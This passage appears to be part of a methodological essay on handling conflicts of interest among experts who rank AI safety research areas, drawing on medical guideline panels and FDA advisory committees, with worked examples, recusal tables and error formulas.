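In two of the 14 chapters, the methodologist and the specialist fell out, and the people involved did not want to work on the next edition. But even the sceptics valued having an unconflicted methodologist on each chapter. Neumann thinks the methodologists' leadership may have done more to limit the influence of conflicts of interest than the restrictions on discussing and voting.

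### Fewer strong recommendations

The share of recommendations that were strong fell from 64 percent in the eighth edition to 33 percent in the ninth. *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength of recommendations* (Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) attributes the change to conflict management and methodology together.

It is difficult to tell how much each contributed. The ninth edition applied GRADE more strictly, so the same evidence could get a lower rating whoever was on the panel. The voting ban probably explains little of the fall, because it affected few recommendations and few people obeyed it. Putting methodologists in charge is a more plausible cause, but they were also the ones applying GRADE more strictly. Separating the two effects would take two panels that used the same evidence and methods, with conflict-of-interest rules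 for only one panel.

A fall in strong recommendations isn't necessarily an improvement either. Doctors need them when the evidence justifies them, and a panel that avoids them out of caution can also harm patients.

A person recused from one guideline can still influence its subject. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* reports that the College restricted the first author of the eighth edition from working on the ninth because of financial and intellectual conflicts. The same person was first author of a Canadian kit on preventing clots that came out three months after the ninth edition. Pfizer partly funded the kit, which, according to the paper, exaggerated the benefits of heparin.

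### The international bleeding guideline

An international panel on bleeding in the upper digestive tract tried almost the opposite arrangement, in which experts with conflicts of interest withdrew from discussions but could still vote. The lawyer Derek Jones, the gastroenterologist Alan Barkun and colleagues published the resulting study in the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2012. McGill University's *Ethics framework urged to manage conflicts of interest in medicine* introduces the study.

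Of the panel's 34 experts, 62 percent declared at least one financial tie. These ties were potentially relevant to eight of the 21 recommendations, and experts with conflicts withdrew from discussing six of those, leaving 19 to 26 people without conflicts in each discussion. The researchers counted the votes of experts with and without ties separately and found that the recusals had not affected the outcomes, though they thought the recusals might have made the discussions less rich.

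The study covered only one meeting and only financial ties. The conflicts may have had no influence, or the unconflicted experts may already have shared their colleagues' views. The study also received arm's-length contributions from AstraZeneca, Abbott Canada and Olympus Canada. But the method is useful for AI surveys, because a team that can identify conflicted votes can publish its results with and without them.

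Voting thresholds also affect how much conflicts matter. For the guideline's 2019 update, *Management of Nonvariceal Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (Barkun, Almadi and colleagues, 2019), 75 percent of voters had to agree before the panel could recommend for or against a treatment. With 20 voters, any six could block a recommendation, so a conflicted minority too small to win a majority vote could still prevent a decision its members disliked.

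### When every item affects the employer

A conflict of interest in medicine usually involves a particular product, so a cardiologist who advises the maker of one drug can leave while the panel discusses that drug and return for a question about exercise.

An AI developer may gain or lose from nearly every item on a list of safety research. Better interpretability could make its models easier to sell, better tests for dangerous capabilities could delay a release, and public research on security could save it money. If its staff had to abstain wherever the company had a stake, they could rate almost none of the items.

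For a ranking, a more practical test is whether an interest gives a rater a reason to put one item above or below the others. A developer's employee who wants more funding for all safety research can still rate research areas, because this doesn't favour any one of them. The test doesn't work for questions such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or how much responsibility developers bear. For those, the team should leave developers' staff out of the main result and report their answers separately.

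Staff may also mark down a rival's research agenda. The *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* barred members from voting if they declared a tie to the maker of a relevant drug or device, or to a competing company. In a survey for funders, though, all the research areas compete for the same money, so applying this rule strictly would disqualify anyone with a favourite. The committee should apply it only to close substitutes, such as two methods of detecting models that deceive users.

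An expert who is recused from rating their own area can still raise its rank by giving the other areas low scores. Suppose ten experts rate four areas from 1 to 5. Nine of them give every area a 4, while the tenth abstains on their own area and gives each of the others a 2. The tenth expert's area then ranks first with an average of 4.0, and the other three average 3.8.

Analysts should recalculate the ranking with all of one conflicted expert's scores removed, repeat this for each conflicted expert, and report any large changes. They should also check whether some people give higher scores in general. If generous raters abstain on interpretability, its average will fall relative to the areas they do rate, even if everyone is honest. Comparing each score with the same person's average can partly correct for this.

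### Five experts and four research areas

Consider a survey covering interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of AI agents, and protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. The invented developer Corvane relies mainly on monitoring for safety, while its competitor Tessol promotes interpretability. The five experts are also invented:

- Ines Kallberg, the university lecturer whose declaration form included Corvane shares, a Corvane grant and an interpretability agenda she had co-written.
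- Owen Matsuda, who leads Corvane's monitoring team and has unvested shares.
- Priya Lindqvist, who co-owns a company that sells tests for dangerous capabilities and gets a third of its income from Corvane.
- Samuel Okoro, a nonprofit researcher with a foundation grant that pays most of his salary for work on protecting weights.
- Helen Brandt, a government engineer who has publicly urged funders to stop supporting interpretability.

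In the table, "rate" means the expert can score the area and comment on it, "advise" means they can give written evidence but no score, and "abstain" means they do neither.

| Expert | Interpretability | Capability tests | Agent monitoring | Weight protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kallberg | Advise: co-wrote an agenda for it | Abstain: tests could delay Corvane's releases and reduce the value of her shares | Abstain: her shares give her a stake in Corvane's main approach | Rate: no particular stake |
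| Matsuda | Abstain: a competitor promotes it | Advise: tests could delay his employer's releases, but he knows how developers run them | Advise: leads this work at Corvane | Rate: no particular stake |
| Lindqvist | Rate: no particular stake | Advise: her company sells them | Abstain: it is a major customer's main approach | Rate: no particular stake |
| Okoro | Rate: no particular stake | Rate: no particular stake | Rate: no particular stake | Advise: his salary depends on it |
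| Brandt | Advise: has campaigned against it | Rate: no particular stake | Rate: no particular stake | Rate: no particular stake |

An expert with a conflict of interest advises if they know something the raters need, and otherwise abstains. Matsuda can advise on testing because he knows how Corvane tests its models, but he should abstain on interpretability, since he has a reason to mark it down and no special knowledge of it to outweigh that.

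Some of these decisions are debatable. If research made better protection of model weights standard practice, Corvane might have to pay for it, so another committee might limit Matsuda to advising on that area too. A committee might also worry that Lindqvist's tests compete with interpretability as a way to check whether a model is safe.

The rule on intellectual conflicts matters most for Brandt. If only financial conflicts stopped people from rating, she could score interpretability, but Kallberg still couldn't because Corvane funds her group. The area would then be scored by a known opponent but no known supporter. Neumann's suggestion of including opposing views works only if both sides remain after financial recusals, so the committee should check who can still rate each item before the survey opens.

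### Live panels, Delphi studies and anonymous surveys

In a live panel, the chair should announce when discussion of the evidence ends and the decision begins, so that conflicted members know when to leave the room. The voting system should accept votes only from eligible members.

Asking an ordinary member with a conflict to leave the room may achieve little if the people running the meeting also have conflicts. Li, Yousefi-Nooraie and colleagues tracked who spoke to whom at a guideline meeting and found that the chair, co-chair and methodologist initiated 53 percent of all communications and received 60 percent. One safeguard is to separate running the project from voting, as the American College of Rheumatology does by keeping its voting panels independent of the core team that leads each guideline (Bass, 2023, *Conflicts of Interest in Guideline Development*).

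In a Delphi study, the survey software can show people only the items they are allowed to rate, and can leave conflicted experts' scores out of the summaries that others see. These limits should apply from the first round, because removing a conflicted expert's score later doesn't undo its effect on participants who have already seen a group average that included it. Conflicted experts can still comment, and the organisers can label their comments with a broad type of interest, such as "works for a developer", if enough participants share that interest to keep the writer anonymous.

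*ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, which gives reporting guidance for consensus studies, recommends that teams report the conflicts of interest of panellists and those directing the study, and explain how they managed them. The possible measures it mentions include excluding panellists from votes on items related to their conflicts and letting them recuse themselves.

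A one-off anonymous survey has no discussion to leave, so the team only has to decide whose scores count. It could use screening questions to make conflicted people skip certain items, but it is usually better to let everyone answer and leave conflicted people's scores out of the main result, since the team can then measure how much difference those scores make. It should tell participants in advance that some scores will be left out, although some people may then answer more cautiously, as the conflicted members of the Japanese gout panel may have done. The team also has to decide which scores count before seeing any, because it could otherwise choose the ranking it preferred.

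Anonymity makes undeclared conflicts harder to find. The antithrombotic researchers could search publications for them because they knew who had attended the conference. A survey team can do the same only if a records officer checks participants' interests before assigning codes.

### Losing the people who know most

The main objection to recusal is that it removes the best-informed people. Several methodologists on the antithrombotic guideline feared that excluding some leaders in the field might have weakened the guideline. The loss could be greater in AI safety, where developers' staff may know of results that nobody else has seen.

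Conflicted experts can still pass much of this knowledge to the raters by giving evidence instead of scores. A monitoring specialist can explain that a technique missed a certain kind of attack, and the raters can question the explanation or ask others about it, which they can't do with a score of 2 out of 5. Giving evidence takes more work than filling in a survey, and some busy experts will refuse if their own score won't count.

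Written evidence is less useful when the knowledge is confidential or hard to explain. An employee who has seen disappointing internal results may not be allowed to describe them, but could still give the method a low score. An employee who wanted to discourage a competitor's research would give the same score. The survey team can't tell the two apart, but it can collect developers' staff scores and publish them separately from everyone else's if there are enough that no individual can be identified. If developers' staff rate an area far below everyone else, a funder should ask them why before spending $10 million on it.

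## What to do when most experts have conflicts

Recusal works only if enough people are left to rate each item. Some subjects in AI safety have few specialists, and most of them may work for a developer or have built the methods under review. Organisers then have to choose between a group that may be biased and a very small one.

### The minority rule in numbers

Suppose 60 experts are willing to serve on a panel and 36 of them have a conflict. Under the Institute of Medicine's standard, conflicted members must be a minority. The panel can take all 24 unconflicted experts and at most 23 of the others, so it has at most 47 members and the organisers must turn away at least 13 experts. The loss grows quickly as conflicts become more common.

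| Conflicted, out of 60 | Unconflicted members | Conflicted members allowed | Largest panel | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 24 | 23 | 47 | 13 |
| 48 | 12 | 11 | 23 | 37 |
| 54 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 49 |

The rule makes most sense for majority votes, where it stops conflicted members from winning alone, although 23 conflicted members out of 47 would need only one more vote. In a survey that averages ratings, a majority has no special power, and the rule removes 13 experts for a small gain. It cuts the conflicted share from 60 to 49 percent, so if every conflicted expert rated an item one point too high, the average would be 0.49 points too high instead of 0.60.

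Organisers should count conflicts separately for each item before deciding that they have too few experts without conflicts. *Impact of conflicts of interest on guideline recommendations* (Häuser, Petzke and colleagues, 2017) analysed the votes on a German guideline for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. Only 29 percent of the 42 participants had no conflict at all, but in every vote, the participants without a relevant conflict outnumbered those with one.

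### When exclusion makes the answer worse

Excluding conflicted experts removes their shared bias, but it also leaves fewer people whose individual errors can cancel out. Four quantities determine which effect is larger:

- *n*, the number of people who rate the item;
- *c*, the share of them with a conflict;
- *b*, the bias that the conflicted raters share;
- *s*, the typical size of each person's independent error.

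Mean squared error, the average squared distance between the survey's result and the best available answer, combines both problems. If the team keeps everyone, the error equals (*cb*)² + *s*²/*n*. If the team excludes the conflicted raters, the first term disappears but only (1 − *c*)*n* people remain, so the error equals *s*²/((1 − *c*)*n*).

Keeping everyone is better when the first expression is smaller. Subtracting *s*²/*n* from both sides leaves *c*²*b*² < *s*²*c*/((1 − *c*)*n*), which simplifies to

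*b* < *s*/√(*nc*(1 − *c*)).

With half the raters conflicted, the limits are as follows.

| Raters | Keep everyone if the shared bias is below |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 × *s* |
| 16 | 0.5 × *s* |
| 34 | 0.34 × *s* |
| 163 | 0.16 × *s* |

All four sizes occur in real AI surveys. Many areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey had four raters, and the largest had 16. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. A large panel has less reason to tolerate conflicts than a small one. It has little random error left to reduce, so it can lose people without becoming much less precise, which a panel of four can't.

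O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of the ratings for the areas with the most and least agreement. These variances give a rough *s* of 0.5 points on their five-point scale for the area with the most agreement and 1.7 points for the area with the least. If half the raters had conflicts, the limit would be about 0.3 points for the first area, which had 16 raters, and almost a full point for the second, which had 12. The real limits are probably somewhat lower, because the published variances include any gap between conflicted and unconflicted raters.

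Readers can use the 95 percent interval around a published average to estimate how large a bias conflicted raters must share before leaving them out improves the estimate. When half the raters have conflicts, the shared bias must exceed about half the width of the interval. Saeri and colleagues' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities had an interval almost 10 percentage points wide, so if half of those raters had conflicts, their shared bias would have to exceed about 5 percentage points.

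Nobody knows how large the bias is in AI surveys, but a team can still calculate the limit in advance and ask whether a bias of that size is plausible. The formula also assumes that conflicted and unconflicted experts are equally well informed. If the conflicted experts know more, excluding them loses more information and the limit rises.

### Bias among the experts who remain

We have so far assumed that the remaining experts are unbiased, which is optimistic. In AI safety, they may include campaigners and nonprofit staff who depend on one foundation for funding. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record.

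If the experts without conflicts share a bias *d*, the mean squared error is (*cb* + (1 − *c*)*d*)² + *s*²/*n* with everyone included, and *d*² + *s*²/((1 − *c*)*n*) with the conflicted experts excluded. The table gives the square root of each, which is the typical error in percentage points. It assumes 100 experts, half of them developers' staff who estimate the risk of a catastrophe 6 points too low, and an independent error of 20 points per person.

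| Bias of the other 50 experts | Typical error, everyone | Typical error, staff excluded | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.8 | Exclude |
| 2 points too low | 4.5 | 3.5 | Exclude |
| 2 points too high | 2.8 | 3.5 | Keep |
| 4 points too high | 2.2 | 4.9 | Keep |
| 6 points too low | 6.3 | 6.6 | Keep |

A fairly small opposing bias reverses the answer. When half the raters have conflicts and the rest are biased in the opposite direction by more than a third as much, keeping everyone is better at any survey size. In the last row, both groups have the same bias, so exclusion shrinks the sample by 50 people without reducing the bias.

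Organisers should therefore check the interests of the people who would remain before excluding anyone.

### How few ratings decide a ranking

The top area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey was research on predicting which new capabilities will emerge as models grow. Its three importance ratings were all 5, and its four tractability ratings (how much $10 million could achieve) averaged 4.25. Its promise score, the product of the two averages, was 21.25. Very small changes to the ratings would have moved it out of first place.

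| Change | Importance | Tractability | Promise score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1st |
| One tractability rating a point lower | 5.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 3rd |
| One importance rating a point lower as well | 4.67 | 4.00 | 18.67 | 5th |

The employers of this area's raters are unknown, so the calculation tests how stable the ranking is and is not an accusation against any participant.

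Excluding conflicted experts would damage this ranking even more than a biased rating would. O'Brien and colleagues dropped any area with fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76 of the original 105. Recusing one of the three people who rated the top area's importance would have removed that area from the ranking. Thirty-four of the 76 areas, including four of the top five, had four or fewer ratings on at least one question, so losing half their raters would have removed all 34.

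### Results with and without conflicted raters

The easiest remedy is to calculate every result with and without the conflicted raters, which requires no extra experts. Researchers did this for the international bleeding guideline. When Häuser and colleagues removed the votes of people with a relevant conflict, two of the 23 fibromyalgia recommendations, on homeopathy and the painkiller tramadol, no longer passed.

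*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a larger study by the consumer group Public Citizen, examined votes at 76 FDA advisory committee meetings on specific drugs between 2001 and 2004. Removing everyone with a financial conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. It would not have reversed the outcome at any meeting.

The study also describes a 2005 meeting, outside its sample, on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. People who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 percent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 percent for people without conflicts. Without the conflicted voters, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. So even though conflicts seldom changed the outcome elsewhere, a survey team shouldn't assume that they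 make no difference to its own results.

Double reporting fails when few people rate each item, because removing any rater changes the average. If two of four raters have conflicts and *s* is one point, dropping them will typically move the average by half a point even if they are unbiased. That could move an area many places in the ranking. A team can check for this by repeatedly removing the same number of raters at random. If these removals often change the ranking as much as dropping the conflicted raters does, the shift is not evidence of bias. With four raters there are only six ways to remove two, so even this check can show very little.

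Delphi studies that report consensus also need a rule for counting people who abstain. If 15 of 20 participants agree and the other five abstain because of conflicts, agreement is 75 percent if the total includes the abstainers and 100 percent if it doesn't. *Deep caries management*, a European dental guideline, leaves conflicted participants out of the calculation. That seems right, since an abstention isn't a vote against. But readers also need to know how many people voted, because a unanimous consensus could come from only three people.

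### Results split by employer

A second option is to publish the answers of developers' staff, academics and others separately. Readers can then see where the groups disagree, and the team doesn't have to decide whose answers count.

How the team defines the groups can change what it finds. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members over 15 years. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members without ties. If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, about 60 percent of those with exclusive ties would do so. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds of members without ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not clearly differ from members without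 ties.

A single "has industry ties" category would have hidden much of this. An AI survey should similarly separate experts who consult for one developer from those who consult for several, if it has enough of both. It should also avoid a broad "industry" category, which would group a developer's safety researcher with an engineer at a bank.

Splitting results by employer is most useful when the groups agree, because a funder can then be more confident that developers' interests didn't produce the result. If the groups clearly disagree, the funder can't tell from the split which ranking to trust. The method fails when the groups are too small to compare or to keep individuals anonymous.

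### Changing the weights

A team can also keep everyone but give the conflicted group less weight. Some German guidelines limit any one organisation's influence in this way. *Treatment of Unspecific Back Pain in Children and Adolescents* gave each participating society one vote, even if it had sent two people. *Initial surgical management of injuries to the upper extremities* also gave each organisation one vote, and it stopped members with moderate or high conflicts from voting.

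An AI survey could treat each developer as one rater, whose score is the average of its employees' scores. A company with 30 employees on the panel would then have no more influence than a company with one. Independent researchers would each count as one rater. This would work less well for nonprofits, because ten organisations that depend on the same foundation would still count as ten raters.

The error formula also gives the best weight for the conflicted group as a whole. Let *L* be the limit from the formula above, *s*/√(*nc*(1 − *c*)). The group's share of the average should be

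*c*/(1 + (*b*/*L*)²).

With no bias, the conflicted group keeps its natural share of the average, *c*. As the bias grows far beyond the limit, the group's share falls towards zero. When the bias equals the limit, keeping the group at its full share and excluding it are equally good, and halving its share is better than either. If half the raters have conflicts, at that level of bias they should count for a quarter of the average, which makes the mean squared error 25 percent lower than keeping them at full share or excluding them.

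The best weight depends on the bias, which is unknown. The team should therefore publish its chosen weight in advance and report how the ranking changes under a few other weights.

Giving each type of employer equal weight can be even worse than not weighting at all. If academia, industry, nonprofits and government had each counted for a quarter in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, its one government respondent would have had as much influence as about 20 academics. Saeri and colleagues suggest adjusting the sample in future studies to represent different groups better, which is safer if it means recruiting more people from the smaller groups.

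### Experts from neighbouring fields

The most direct remedy for a shortage of unconflicted experts is to find more. McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, describe the difficulty as a "shared pool" dilemma, in which the knowledge that makes scientists useful to a regulator also makes them attractive to the companies it regulates. They surveyed 92 members of FDA advisory committees, many of whom seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. But McComas and colleagues point out that US agencies have some freedom to look more widely, because they have no set standard for expertise.

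The FDA paid a consulting firm to test whether replacements for conflicted experts existed. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 committee members on their experience, publications and citations. Members who needed a waiver (permission to take part despite a financial conflict) scored 0.40 on average, compared with 0.31 for the others, a gap equivalent to about 260 extra publications, all else equal. However, among members with waivers, those with larger financial interests were no more expert. The FDA might therefore have been able to exclude the members with the largest conflicts without losing its best experts.

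Ackerley and colleagues then looked for replacements for 17 members with waivers. In about 88 hours, they found 70 candidates with an average score of 0.54. But the candidates' published disclosures suggested that many would need waivers too, and Ackerley and colleagues concluded that the chances of creating a conflict-free panel were "speculative". They didn't ask the candidates whether they would serve.

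Several public interest groups reanalysed the study and told the head of the FDA that its conclusion didn't follow from the data, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). They also said the agency could easily find qualified people. "Easily" seems too strong if many candidates had conflicts, but the FDA hadn't looked very widely. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, found in *FDA Advisory Committees* that officials considered word of mouth the best way to recruit, although it produced a limited number of names. GAO thought more outreach might have eased the shortage. Public Citizen's study also found that seven of 16 committees had kept conflicts to 20 percent of attendances or fewer.

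AI survey teams recruit in similar ways. Saeri and colleagues found some of their panel by asking participants to nominate colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues invited 45 more people when they saw that some subjects had few responses, but they still had too few ratings to rank any of the areas under fairness, privacy, ethics or accountability. Teams probably need to recruit from the start for subjects likely to get few responses, and to pay people for their time.

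Neighbouring fields could supply some of the missing raters. Several respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey thought AI evaluation should borrow methods from experimental psychology, such as checking whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Experimental psychologists could therefore rate research on evaluation methods, and people who protect industrial secrets could rate research on securing model weights.

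Outsiders usually know less about the details, so a team needs more of them. If an outsider's independent error is twice as large as a specialist's, four outsiders provide as much information as one specialist. Replacing the 13 experts turned away in the first example would take 52 outsiders. This calculation fails if the outsiders all misunderstand a question in the same way, because averaging their answers doesn't remove a shared bias. A short briefing and a few test questions would help to catch this.

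Experts from neighbouring fields cannot always replace those with conflicts. Public Citizen's study mentions an FDA committee that met to discuss a diabetes drug's heart risks without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict.

Replacements can also have interests that organisers overlook. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' ties than to those of its scientific members. The representatives may belong to advocacy groups partly funded by drug companies. On an AI panel, a civil liberties campaigner or a bank's head of security might look independent but work for an organisation with a stake in the results. All replacements should complete the same declaration as the specialists.

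### Facts from insiders, judgements from others

If only developers' staff understand a subject, they can advise while other people give the ratings. Some FDA waivers work this way.

This arrangement can weaken disclosure if organisers require it only of voters. In the period Public Citizen studied, the FDA required conflict-of-interest statements from voting members but not from guest speakers or the drug company's consultants. One committee member was recused because he had invented a competing product, but he presented in the public part of the same meeting. He disclosed his interest, although members of the public who spoke didn't have to.

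A more serious problem is that insiders can choose which facts to supply. If a developer's staff describe three successful tests of a monitoring method and leave out seven failures, every rater will overestimate how well it works. The raters have no conflicts, so comparing the results with and without conflicted raters won't reveal the bias.

The team can reduce this risk by writing the factual questions itself and sending the same ones to several developers. "How many times did you test this method, and how often did it fail?" leaves developers less room to pick favorable results than "How well does this method work?" The team should also tell the raters which questions each developer declined to answer. The remedy still fails when only one developer has the relevant information and won't let anyone check it, and raters should then treat the information as a company's claim about its own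 work.

### Choosing a remedy

The table uses the 60 experts from the first example to show how much the choice matters. It assumes that all 60 rate one item from 1 to 5, that each has an independent error of one point, and that the 36 with conflicts share the bias at the top of each column. Each figure is the typical error in the average rating.

| Method | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.25 | Bias of 0.5 |
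|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 60 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Minority rule, 47 experts | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Only the 24 without conflicts | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All 60, with the best weights | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The 24 plus 52 outsiders | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The last row assumes that the outsiders have no shared bias and that each counts a quarter as much as a specialist. Only someone who knows the bias can use the weights in the row above.

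With this many raters, leaving out the conflicted experts is a reasonable precaution. It raises the typical error by 0.06 points if the bias is small and lowers it by 0.13 if the bias is large. The team can still publish the result for all 60 experts alongside the restricted one. Recruiting outsiders looks even better, but finding and briefing 52 of them could cost more than the rest of the survey.

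If an item has only four raters and two of them have conflicts, excluding those two would raise the typical error from 0.56 to 0.71 points, even if they share a bias of 0.5 points. Keeping them is better, but an error of 0.56 points is still too large to rank areas whose averages differ by a tenth of a point. If the team can't recruit more raters for such an item, it should leave the item out of the ranking and publish the raters' comments, provided these don't identify anyone.
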